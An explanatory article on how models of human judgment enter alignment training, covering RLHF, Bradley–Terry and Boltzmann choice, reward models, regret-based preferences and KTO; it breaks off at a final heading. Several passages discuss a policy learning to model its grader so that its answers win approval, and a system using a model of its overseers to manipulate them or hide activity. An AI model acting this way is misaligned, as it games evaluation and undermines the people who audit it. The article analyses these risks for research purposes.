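# Explicit, learned and emergent models of humans in alignment training methods

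## Where human models enter the training of AI systems

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from learning to predict the next word in text that people wrote. It can then continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions well, so developers train it further. Much of the behavior they want, such as a clear explanation or a tactful refusal, is easier to recognize than to define in a formula. Developers therefore ask people which of several outputs is better and train the system on their answers. The best-known way of doing this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, each attempt gets a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward attempts more likely.

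A method that trains on human judgments has to contain some information about the people who make them. A "human model" is any part of a training method or trained system that contains information about how people judge, choose or behave. Some human models are equations, some are whole neural networks, and some form inside the trained system without anyone designing them.

### One pass through RLHF

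Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built the loop for Atari games and simulated robots. A person compared two one- to two-second clips of the system's behavior and picked the better one. One neural network learned to predict these picks, and a second learned to act in ways the first would score highly. Reinforcement learning takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than anyone could watch, but the predictor reduced the share people had to judge to less than 1%. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

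OpenAI applied this loop to language models, and its InstructGPT method became standard. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team started with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. From these rankings, which covered some 33,000 prompts, the team trained a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the language model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, answered prompts, and the reward model scored each answer in place of a person. An algorithm shifted the policy's weights (the numbers that determine a network's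 behavior) toward answers with higher scores. A penalty for straying too far from the starting model discouraged the policy from exploiting flaws in the scoring. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Current practice is messier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats RLHF as one component of a longer "post-training" process with many rounds and several kinds of reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production pipelines in which developers keep revising the comparisons and the reward models. But the parts of the InstructGPT process are still recognizable, and that version is enough to show where information about people can enter training.

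### A rater picks the wrong answer

Suppose a user asks how long a 60-watt bulb takes to use one kilowatt-hour. Answer A is "About 16.7 hours", which is correct. Answer B explains what a watt is and sets out the steps in tidy paragraphs, but wrongly concludes that it takes six hours. A rater comparing the two does not do the division and picks B.

To learn from this click, the training code needs a rule that connects scores with choices. InstructGPT's rule is the usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers B to A depends only on the difference between their scores:

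P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If B scores one point higher than A, the formula puts the chance of choosing B at 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices more probable under the formula, so if the rater chose B, it raises B's score relative to A's. The formula is an explicit choice model, an equation that gives the probability of a human choice once the rewards are known. The designers wrote it before collecting any choices. Christiano and colleagues added another assumption about people, a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make some errors even when the better option is obvious. Neither version has a term for consistent errors, such as a rater reliably missing bad arithmetic in fluent prose.

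The reward model is a different sort of human model. It is trained to predict raters' verdicts, although the training process uses it as a measure of quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a forerunner of InstructGPT, describes a reward model that predicts the log odds that a summary is the better one "as judged by our labelers". Ouyang and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their whole procedure aligns the model with the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves. If raters often choose as the bulb rater did, the network will learn to give polished responses high scores. The designers chose to train the network and chose what it should predict, but they did not specify that polish should raise the score, and they may not know that it does.

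The policy has no direct contact with the rater and receives only scores. The simplest possible result is a habit of writing polished paragraphs. This habit reflects what the judge rewards, but the policy need not represent the judge to have it. The policy might also come to represent what its judge rewards and use that information to choose among possible answers, giving a long explanation to a judge who likes explanations and a bare number to a judge who checks numbers. This representation is an emergent judge model, which develops without anyone writing it or training a separate network to hold it.

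There is some evidence that models of humans can emerge during training. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) found that agents trained by reinforcement learning had picked up information about the preferences of people in their environment, and that a predictor of those preferences could learn from less data by using this information. For language models, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning, a model's beliefs about its grader gained influence on its behavior relative to its beliefs about what other parties want. The paper also considers more mundane explanations, such as the later model finding documents about graders more believable.

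| Human model | Who put it there | Where it is stored | What it was fitted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit choice model | The designers, as an equation | The code of the loss function | Usually nothing; the designers choose it in advance |
| Reward model | The designers chose the network and its task; training supplied the content | The weights of a separate network | Recorded verdicts |
| Emergent judge model | Nobody on purpose; it arises as training optimizes the policy | The policy's weights, mixed with everything else the policy has learned | The reward signal, on top of whatever the policy already held about people |

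### Why approval can be weak evidence

The obvious way for a developer to check the policy before release is to show people some of its answers, but a rater who preferred B during training will probably prefer B again. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Kumar of DeepMind and Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, builds a general argument on this problem.

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish actual preferences from procedures for evaluating them, though people often use "human preferences" for both. Actual preferences are what people want upon reflection, and people may not have full access to them. The procedures are proxies, such as approval, or what looks good to someone with limited information and little time. In the light bulb example, the user wants the right number of hours, but the rater clicks on the answer that looks right. Human models, in Kumar and Garrabrant's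 sense, capture the evaluation procedures.

In one example, a powerful AI system designs a mass transit network for a new city. The builders are not sure the system is safe, so they run it in isolation on data for made-up cities, then for stranger ones. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The builders must then decide whether to go ahead with the real city.

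Kumar and Garrabrant's answer depends on how the system produced its designs. The builders cannot measure actual preferences directly, so they evaluate the designs using human judgment. If the system used a model of human judgment to produce the designs, it has partly selected them for passing that evaluation. Some bad designs look good. These may be easier to produce than good designs, and to the extent that they are, selecting for approval will find them. The builders' approval is therefore weaker evidence that a design is good than if the system had used only knowledge of transit. In Kumar and Garrabrant's terms, human modeling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the audit (how much one reveals about the other), which makes the audit less independent.

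In a hypothetical example, half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. If a model of its reviewers lets the system get 80% of its bad designs approved, that probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%, barely above the 50% before review.

A system that models people might also produce good designs more often, since it has more information about what people want. If 80% of its designs were good, an approved one would again be good about 82% of the time. The city would do equally well, but review would have raised the figure by only two points, compared with thirty-two before. The argument is therefore strong as a claim about how much evidence approval provides. Kumar and Garrabrant also suggest that an approved design is more likely to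 be good when it comes from a system without human models, but that holds only if the two systems are about equally competent.

One analogy compares human models to the past tests a student might use to prepare for an exam. A student who studies the material gets a score that reflects knowledge of it, while studying past tests produces a score that reflects skill at passing tests. The higher that second score is, the less it reveals about anything else.

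Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving human models out would not make the audit fully independent. If the builders keep rejecting flawed designs, debugging the system and trying again, then over many versions they too select for whatever gets past them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only once per version, whereas a system with a human model faces it within its own optimization. The argument is also much weaker where reviewers have a check that does not depend on appearances, such as dividing 1,000 by 60 to see that B is wrong.

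The same post gives reasons besides weak audits for keeping human models out of a system. A system with a good psychological model of its overseers can much more easily manipulate them or hide an activity from them. A programming error could also have worse results in a system that holds detailed information about human preferences than in one that holds none. Researchers disagree about whether these dangers justify avoiding human models altogether.

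### Auditing a human model, and removing one

Kumar and Garrabrant's audit examines a system's outputs. One can also audit the human model itself. From here on, "audit" means locating that model, reading its content, testing that content against human data, and correcting it.

The reward model from the bulb example is easy to locate because the developer has the file. Reading it is harder because its content is spread over billions of weights, but the developer can give it pairs of answers that differ only in polish and see how much the scores differ. To test it, the developer compares its scores with what people choose. Kumar and Garrabrant's distinction matters again here, because a reward model that scores B above A is an accurate model of the rater but a poor guide to what the user wanted. New judgments from equally hurried raters would match its scores, so exposing the fault requires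 raters who have a calculator or the time to do the division. To correct the model, the developer adds better comparisons and trains it again.

Removal means taking a human model out so that its information is gone and does not return. The result depends greatly on whether the model is removed from the training method or from the deployed system. Removing it from the method means training without it, for example by replacing the bulb rater with a script that accepts 16.7 and rejects six. If it is removed from the deployed system, that system no longer holds the information.

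In the standard recipe, the reward model is only a training tool, and developers serve the policy to users. They can delete the reward model after training, but the policy keeps whatever it learned from the reward model's scores. Developers can also omit the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, as in direct preference optimization, and the raters' verdicts will still shape the result. A policy pretrained on a large part of the internet also contains a good deal of information about people before any rater compares anything. For this reason, Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

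### When the judge is a machine

A language model or a program can take the place of a human rater. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs about a dollar or more, and one by a leading AI model less than a cent. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which popularized AI feedback, has a language model choose between two answers using a written list of principles. Other developers have a language model grade answers against a rubric, a checklist written for the particular prompt. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result directly. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) takes its rankings from the model being fine-tuned and fits a rubric-based reward model to them. Lambert judges that AI feedback has not completely replaced human data, and offers the rule of thumb that human judgments are noisier but less biased than AI judgments.

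If a policy trained in this way comes to represent its grader, it has acquired a model of humans to the extent that the grader's verdicts carry information about how people judge. A reward model trained on human comparisons passes on its raters' tastes, together with its own errors in approximating them. A prompted language model learned from human writing, and usually from human feedback too, so it may well share the bulb rater's weakness for polish. It also has its own quirks. Lambert, for example, cites evidence that language models prefer their own answers to those of other models. The test is whether what the policy has learned would also predict the verdicts of people who had no part in building the grader. The rule that polished answers win might pass, but the rule that answers win by sounding like the grading model probably would not, and a policy that exploits that rule has modeled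 only its grader.

A script that compares the final number with 16.7 carries very little information about humans. A policy could learn that the script checks only the last line, but that is a fact about the script, not about people. Still, a person decided what the script should check and what it could skip, and Kumar and Garrabrant note that even tasks as abstract as puzzles contain some information about their designers.

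## Boltzmann and Bradley–Terry as stated models of human choice

The explicit choice model is the one kind of human model that anyone can read in full, because it is a single line of mathematics. The usual line comes from the Boltzmann-rational model, in which a person tends to pick the better option and does so more reliably the better it is. For a person choosing from a set of options C, the probability of picking option c is

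P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The reward r(c) is a number for how good the person finds option c. The exponential turns each reward into a positive weight, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly rewards steer the choice. At β = 0 every weight is 1, so the person picks at random. As β grows, the best option takes nearly all the probability. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worse option, and *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), which estimates the reliability of individual workers from their comparisons, allows values from −1 to 1.

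If there are only two options, A and B, then P(B) = exp(β·r(B)) / (exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β·r(B)) gives

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(B) − r(A)))) = σ(β(r(B) − r(A))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and with β = 1 it is the rule that InstructGPT's reward model trains on.

### Where the formula came from

The logician Ernst Zermelo described the two-option rule in 1929 as a way to rank chess players, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, published their version in 1952. They gave each item a positive strength and set its chance of winning to its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as exp(β·r) gives the formula above. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended the rule to larger sets of options. The economist Daniel McFadden's conditional logit, from the 1970s, gives the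 same probabilities but assumes that a person always takes the option with the highest utility, where each utility includes a random term that the researcher cannot see. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces the preference methods now used on language models back to McFadden through later work on inferring rewards from behavior.

None of this explains why human error should take an exponential form. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify it using Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose all we know about a person is that their choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Many probability distributions fit this. Under the principle of maximum entropy, we choose the most spread-out one because it assumes nothing further. We find it by maximizing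 −Σ P(c)·log P(c) while holding the average reward fixed and making the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives log P(c) = β·r(c) + constant, which is the Boltzmann formula, with β as the multiplier on the average-reward constraint. Each ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger ε means a smaller β.

This is a good argument for using the formula as a default when a developer knows only the average shortfall, but it is not evidence that people choose this way. If the developer also knows that raters miss arithmetic errors in fluent prose, that adds a second constraint, and the most spread-out distribution that satisfies both will generally differ from the one the formula gives.

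### What 80% agreement reveals

Suppose 80% of raters comparing the two answers to the light bulb question pick B, the polished one with the wrong number. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of four to one equal exp(β(r(B) − r(A))), so β(r(B) − r(A)) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If β is 1, B's reward is 1.39 higher than A's. If β is 2, it is 0.69 higher.

Collecting more comparisons cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards. Each probability depends only on β times a difference in reward, so doubling β and halving all the rewards changes none of them. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) mostly leaves β out, because rescaling the reward has the same effect. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* keeps a β for every worker, so its algorithm repeatedly rescales the rewards to a standard size and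 adjusts the workers' βs to compensate.

Comparisons can reveal how consistent one group is relative to another only with an extra assumption. Suppose a second group of raters picks B two-thirds of the time. Its odds are two to one, and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 is half of the first group's ln 4. If both groups value the answers identically, the second group's β is half the first's. The data would fit just as well if the second group were equally consistent but found B only half as much better. The same problem arises for individuals in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), which gives each person their own β and preferences and at first estimates only the product of the two. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), β varies from one comparison to the next according to how reliable the feedback is likely to be. Rescaling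 the reward cannot absorb these differences, because all the comparisons share a single reward function.

The choice of scale can affect the trained policy. RLHF penalizes the policy for straying from the starting model, and Rawat gives the policy that best balances the reward against this penalty. It produces each answer with probability proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(r/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. If the starting model is equally likely to give A or B and λ is 0.5, a gap of 1.39 makes the policy sixteen times as likely to give B as A, while a gap of 0.69 makes it only four times as likely. The same raters' clicks could lead to either policy, depending on the scale. In practice, developers tune λ by trial and error, which also compensates for the scale they chose.

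The comparisons also do not determine the zero point of the reward. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the gap between them unchanged, and therefore the probability too. In an example from Rawat, an operator decides whether to keep or replace an engine. At low mileage, one reward function gives 1.0 for keeping it and −0.5 for replacing it, and another gives about 0.24 and −1.26. Both gaps are 1.5, so the two functions predict identical preferences. At high mileage the two functions also agree on the gap, but they differ by another constant. Likewise, when raters only compare a language model's answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own free constant. These comparisons therefore cannot show that an answer scoring 2 on the bulb question is better than one scoring 1 on a request for a poem.

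Adding a constant to the reward can do a great deal of harm when the system controls how long a task lasts, though it does none when the system only chooses among answers to one prompt. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world in which an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding two points to every step means the agent gains one point per step instead, so its best strategy is to avoid the goal forever. If people compare clips of equal length by adding up the rewards in them, their preferences are the same in both cases. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be part of the reason researchers often make every episode run for a fixed time.

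### Reward-rational choice

In a comparison both options are in plain view. Other behavior also carries information about what people want, such as grabbing a robot's arm or switching the robot off, but it is less obvious what the person was choosing between. Jeon and colleagues proposed a way to treat all such behavior as Boltzmann-rational choice. The designer specifies a choice set, meaning everything the person could have done, and a grounding map ψ, which translates each of those options into a trajectory, a full course of robot behavior that the reward function can score. The probability of the person's action is then

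P(c) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′))).

| Feedback | Choice set | What each option maps to |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | Itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given at that moment | The robot's path, bent to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Switching off, or doing nothing | The path so far followed by standing still, or the whole planned path |

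Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug on its way to a goal when its owner switches it off. The owner had two options. Doing nothing maps to the planned path across the rug, and switching the robot off maps to the path so far, with the robot standing still for the remaining time. Under one guess about what the owner wants, reaching the goal is worth 2 and crossing the rug is worth −3, so the planned path scores −1 and stopping scores 0. With β = 1, the owner would switch the robot off with probability σ(1), or 73%. Under a second guess, the rug does not matter, so the planned path scores 2 and the probability of switching off is σ(−2), or 12%. If both guesses were equally likely beforehand, the first is now 86% likely, even though the owner gave no explanation.

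Corrections need a more complex map. Suppose a robot arm is following a planned path and a person pushes it away from the table. The choice set contains every push the person could have made at that moment. To ground a push, the method finds a new path with the same start and end points that passes through the pushed position at the right time and otherwise stays as close as possible to the old path. Its measure of closeness links neighboring moments, so the path bends smoothly instead of jumping. The formula then compares the reward of this path with those of the paths other pushes would have produced. A ten-centimeter push is therefore evidence that ten centimeters was better than both five and twenty.

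Every kind of feedback now has a probability under the same reward function, so a robot can combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities, assuming the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is known. Each kind can have its own β.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) still use the scheme in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, to ask which feedback a teacher should give. They let β go to infinity, so that each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen trajectory must score at least as high as the alternative, and measure how many reward functions satisfy these constraints. With a budget of five pieces of feedback, demonstrations rule out the most reward functions, because one demonstration counts as a choice over many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons rule out the most, because they can rank trajectories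 that no sensible demonstrator would show. Jeon and colleagues had found a similar pattern, with demonstrations most useful at the start and comparisons later. In both studies the feedback follows the formula by construction, so the results show how informative human feedback would be if people chose this way.

The weak point is the choice set, which usually exists only in the designer's specification. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that designers may get it wrong and infer the wrong reward as a result. Designers also specify different choice sets for the same behavior. Larian and colleagues treat a correction as a choice between the old path and the new one, so the ten-centimeter push is no longer evidence against a five-centimeter push. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) treats an emergency stop as a choice among all the moments at which the person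 could have stopped the robot. In a task with 99 steps, that makes 100 options, including letting the robot finish. A person acting at random would then stop at any particular moment with probability 1%, compared with 50% if there were only two options, so the two versions lead to different conclusions from the same button press.

### What the formula assumes about people

The formula gives each option one fixed score, whatever the choice set. B's score cannot depend on which answer appears next to it, which one the rater reads first or how tired the rater is. When a developer pools many raters, the score cannot depend on the rater either. The 80% in the bulb example could come from unsure raters who each pick B four times out of five, or from a population in which four-fifths always pick B and one-fifth always do the division and pick A. Bradley–Terry assigns the same gap of 1.39 in both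 cases, although nobody in the second case chooses at random. Rawat points out that fitting one score to people who disagree amounts to adopting a rule for aggregating their preferences, even if the developer never meant to choose one.

The formula also makes errors depend only on the gap in reward between two answers. Raters should make as many mistakes comparing two excellent answers one point apart as comparing two terrible answers one point apart. Similarly, a misspelled word in the first line and a wrong division at the end should produce the same error rate if they lower the reward equally. If raters overlook the wrong division more often, the formula can represent this only as a smaller difference in reward, which misattributes the raters' inattention to the answers themselves.

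Another assumption is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options stay the same when a third is added. Suppose raters see A, B and a copy of B with a few words changed. If the copy scores the same as B, the three weights are in the ratio 1:4:4, and A's share falls from 20% to about 11%. But if the raters who pick A are the ones who check the arithmetic, another wrong answer gives them no reason to switch, so A should keep its 20% while the two polished answers split the rest. Training on pairs never presents this situation directly. It matters more for demonstrations, where the choice set contains an enormous number of trajectories, many of them near-copies, and every copy adds to the denominator of the choice probability.

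Finally, the formula requires preferences to be transitive in probability. If people usually prefer B to A and C to B, they must prefer C to A at least as strongly as in either of those comparisons. Bradley–Terry also fixes how strong that preference must be, because the odds multiply. If 80% prefer B to A and 80% prefer C to B, the odds are four to one in each comparison, so the odds for C over A must be sixteen to one, or about 94%. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which most people prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. Voting theorists have known since the eighteenth century that such a cycle can appear in pooled data even when every rater has a consistent ranking.

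### Judging decisions by regret

A designer can keep the Boltzmann formula and change what goes into it. When people compare clips of behavior, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the standard input is the sum of the rewards within each clip, or partial return. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider where a clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall but stops before the crash, and another shows a car escaping the wall with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most viewers would presumably prefer the second.

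Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the behavior in a clip falls short of the best possible behavior. Let V*(s) be the most reward an agent can collect from situation s onward. If actions have predictable results, then

regret(clip) = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end)),

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ(regret(clip 2) − regret(clip 1)).

Suppose an agent loses one point per step and starts five steps from its goal, so V*(start) = −5. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, which loses 2 points and leaves 3 still to lose, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the other clip it takes two steps away, which loses 2 points and leaves 7 still to lose, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The partial returns are equal, so the standard model predicts an even split, but the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

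When chance plays a part, Knox and colleagues replace this definition with one that judges each action by its expected result. Buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins, and the regret model predicts that people will mark it down. The model also requires people to recognize good behavior, which is hard in a domain where they lack expertise. But it avoids the problem with constants, because adding two points per step changes the best behavior, and so changes the regrets and the predicted preferences. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences generated by regret would always identify a reward function with the correct optimal behavior.

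To see which model fits people better, the researchers taught online workers a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid to a destination while avoiding sheep. The instructions stated all the payoffs in dollars, so the researchers knew the true reward and could compute the partial return and regret of every clip. After removing subjects who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction error, measured as log loss, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. A model that gave every actual choice a probability of about 57% would have a loss of 0.57, and the equivalent probability for partial return is 54%. Regret describes the choices better, though neither model is very good. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because subjects could call two clips equally good, and no model can do better than guessing on those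 pairs.

A clip's regret is the negative sum of its actions' optimal advantages, which measure how much worse each action is than the best one available. The regret formula therefore has the same form as the partial-return formula, with advantages in place of rewards. If people judge by regret but the training code uses the partial-return formula, the network learns advantages and the developer mistakes them for rewards, the error named in the title of *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023).

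The dispute matters less for language models. Knox and colleagues note that the two models coincide when both clips start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. Two complete answers to one prompt fit these conditions fairly well. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that the main method of fine-tuning language models can be derived from either model. It also describes partial return as still appealing because it makes learning a reward simpler.

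### Gains, losses and a reference point

Regret changes the quantity that people are supposed to compare. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, make a larger change and give up on modeling comparisons. Their starting point is prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people decide under uncertainty. In that theory people judge an outcome z as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point z₀, and its subjective value is

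v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for a gain, and v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α for a loss.

In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with monetary gambles, the median α was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25. An α below 1 means that each additional dollar counts for a little less than the one before. The λ measures loss aversion, and a value of 2.25 means that losing $100 hurts 2.25 times as much as gaining $100 pleases.

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) adapts this function to train a language model on single answers that someone has labeled desirable or undesirable, such as a thumbs up for B with no A in sight. Its "outcome" is r, the logarithm of how much more likely the policy is to give the answer than the starting model was. The reference point z₀ is a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model overall. Because the exponent α made training numerically unstable, Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced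 the power function with a logistic curve:

v = λ_D·σ(β(r − z₀)) for a desirable answer, and v = λ_U·σ(β(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable one.

Training maximizes the average v. Here β controls how quickly the curve flattens, which Ethayarajh and colleagues interpret as risk aversion, and is not the rationality parameter. The formula contains no choice probabilities, so KTO's stated model describes how people value an answer, rather than how they choose, as RLHF's does.

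It is debatable how much of that model still describes people. The reference point remains, and Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished an agent according to how well it did relative to their expectations. Loss aversion, the greater weight that people in the gambling experiments gave to losses than to gains, is mostly gone. By default λ_D and λ_U are both 1. When the two kinds of label are unequal in number, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that give desirable answers in total between 1 and 1.5 times the influence of undesirable ones, a range they chose because it did well on benchmarks.

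Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization on models with 1 to 30 billion weights. In one experiment, KTO scored 53.5% on a set of school math problems and direct preference optimization scored 40.0%. Removing the reference point lowered KTO's score to 49.5%, and using a curve shaped more like the one in direct preference optimization lowered it to 42.5%. These results show that the function's shape matters, but not that it matters because people value answers that way. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer the more mundane explanation that a curve that flattens at both ends makes training ignore examples at the extremes, many of which are mislabeled. Later methods have kept the formula. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual, and *SLIME* (2026) presents KTO as one of the established alternatives to training on pairs.

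Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that comparisons cannot determine values of this kind. Suppose A and B score 0 and 1.39, the reference point is 0 and KTO's β is 1. The logistic curve gives them values of 0.50 and 0.80, so the person finds B much more satisfying. If both scores rise by 3 and the reference point stays at 0, the values become 0.95 and 0.99, so the person is very satisfied with either answer. Bradley–Terry predicts an 80% preference for B in both cases, so a developer who has only the comparisons cannot tell how much a rater cares about the difference.

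## Testing, replacing and dropping a stated choice model

Bradley–Terry is an equation, so anyone can work out which patterns of choice it rules out and look for them in data. For example, it rules out cycles, which three raters can produce even if each is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and the last ranks them Z, X, Y. Then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar example to argue that the formula wastes data, since a developer who wanted it to hold would have to keep one person's choices and discard the rest.

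*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same proportions to show why no set of scores can fit them. A two-thirds preference means odds of two to one, so X must score ln 2 ≈ 0.69 more than Y, Y must score 0.69 more than Z, and Z must score 0.69 more than X. These gaps add up to 2.08, but the gaps around any loop of scores must add up to zero. The best compromise gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

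### Cycles in human choices

If three raters each ranked three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (about 6%) would form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that the chance of a cycle approaches 100% as the number of answers grows, by splitting the answers into separate groups of three and multiplying the chances that each group has no cycle. With three random raters and 60 answers, the chance of a cycle is at least 68%. Real raters agree far more than random ones, so cycles should be rarer among them.

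Some of the best data comes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-4 won more than half of its comparisons with each of the other models selected from that dataset, but that the votes did not fit a total ordering of the models. A developer who only wants the best model could accept this. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) fitted models that allow cycles to data on elections, games and joke ratings. Even the most cyclic trio in the learned model formed a fairly mild cycle, in which the weakest of the three preferences was 59%.

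A broader test is whether Bradley–Terry could have produced a dataset. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) writes the formula as a logistic regression, adds extra terms, and checks whether they improve the fit by more than chance would. The test rejected Bradley–Terry with very high confidence on all eight real-world datasets. These are mainly records of games, although the paper also tested votes on language models. With enough data, such a test will reject a formula that is only slightly wrong, so a developer cannot judge from the result how much damage the error does.

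Passing a test of transitivity can be even less informative. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that the usual tests start by assuming transitivity, so a failure to reject it may only mean that there was too little data. Toyoda's test starts by assuming that transitivity is violated, and supports transitivity only if there is enough evidence to reject that assumption. It tests the weak form of transitivity, which means that if X beats Y at least half the time and Y beats Z at least half the time, then X beats Z at least half the time.

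Suppose a developer collects 100 comparisons for each pair, and X beats Y 80 times, Y beats Z 80 times and X beats Z 60 times. Toyoda's test statistic is 4.03, just short of the 4.23 needed for significance at the 5% level. One more win for X over Z would take it past that threshold, but 61 wins would still be far below the 94 or so that Bradley–Terry predicts from the other two results. Toyoda tried the test only on simulated data.

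### Effects of the other answers and of the presentation

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that choices between texts must violate independence from irrelevant alternatives, because any text has near-equivalents. With longer lists of answers, the violation can reverse a reward model's scores. Suppose 70% of raters like detailed answers and 30% like short ones, and each rater chooses from one short answer and three detailed ones. The 70% is split among the three detailed answers, so each gets about 23%, while the short one gets 30%. The reward model then scores the short answer higher, though most raters prefer detailed ones. Xu and colleagues report this reversal with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from the wordier GPT-4. They acknowledge that the problem is not pronounced in the standard approach, which uses pairs. InstructGPT's training loss, for example, broke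 each of the contractors' rankings into pairs.

One possible repair is to let an option's score depend on the other options shown. *DeepHalo* (2026), a neural choice model, starts with each option's own value and adds a term for every other option present, then a term for every pair of others, and so on. This can represent the decoy effect, in which a clearly worse alternative makes an option look better. With comparisons of two answers, however, if every pair can have its own context term, the model can fit any set of percentages, including a cycle. The data then no longer determines how much of a preference comes from the answers themselves.

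Presentation can affect choices even when the options are identical. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Under the formula, equal rewards should produce equal shares, so it could fit these choices only by assigning different rewards to identical stockings.

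In Wu's own experiment, 50 people did a standard RLHF comparison task, each choosing between two AI answers 20 times. After four of these choices, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

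This is weaker evidence against the formula than it may appear. The swap came after the click, so it does not show that the click itself was arbitrary, and some justifications drew on the answer the person had originally picked. A swap also counted as detected only if the participant explicitly said the answer was not their choice, yet 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness. The participants' agreement with the dataset's existing labels is more directly relevant, at only 56.1% when chance would give 50%. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests placing responses on a spectrum from stable preferences to clicks with no preference behind them, but notes that the field has no tools for telling where a given response falls.

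### Mixed raters and the Borda count

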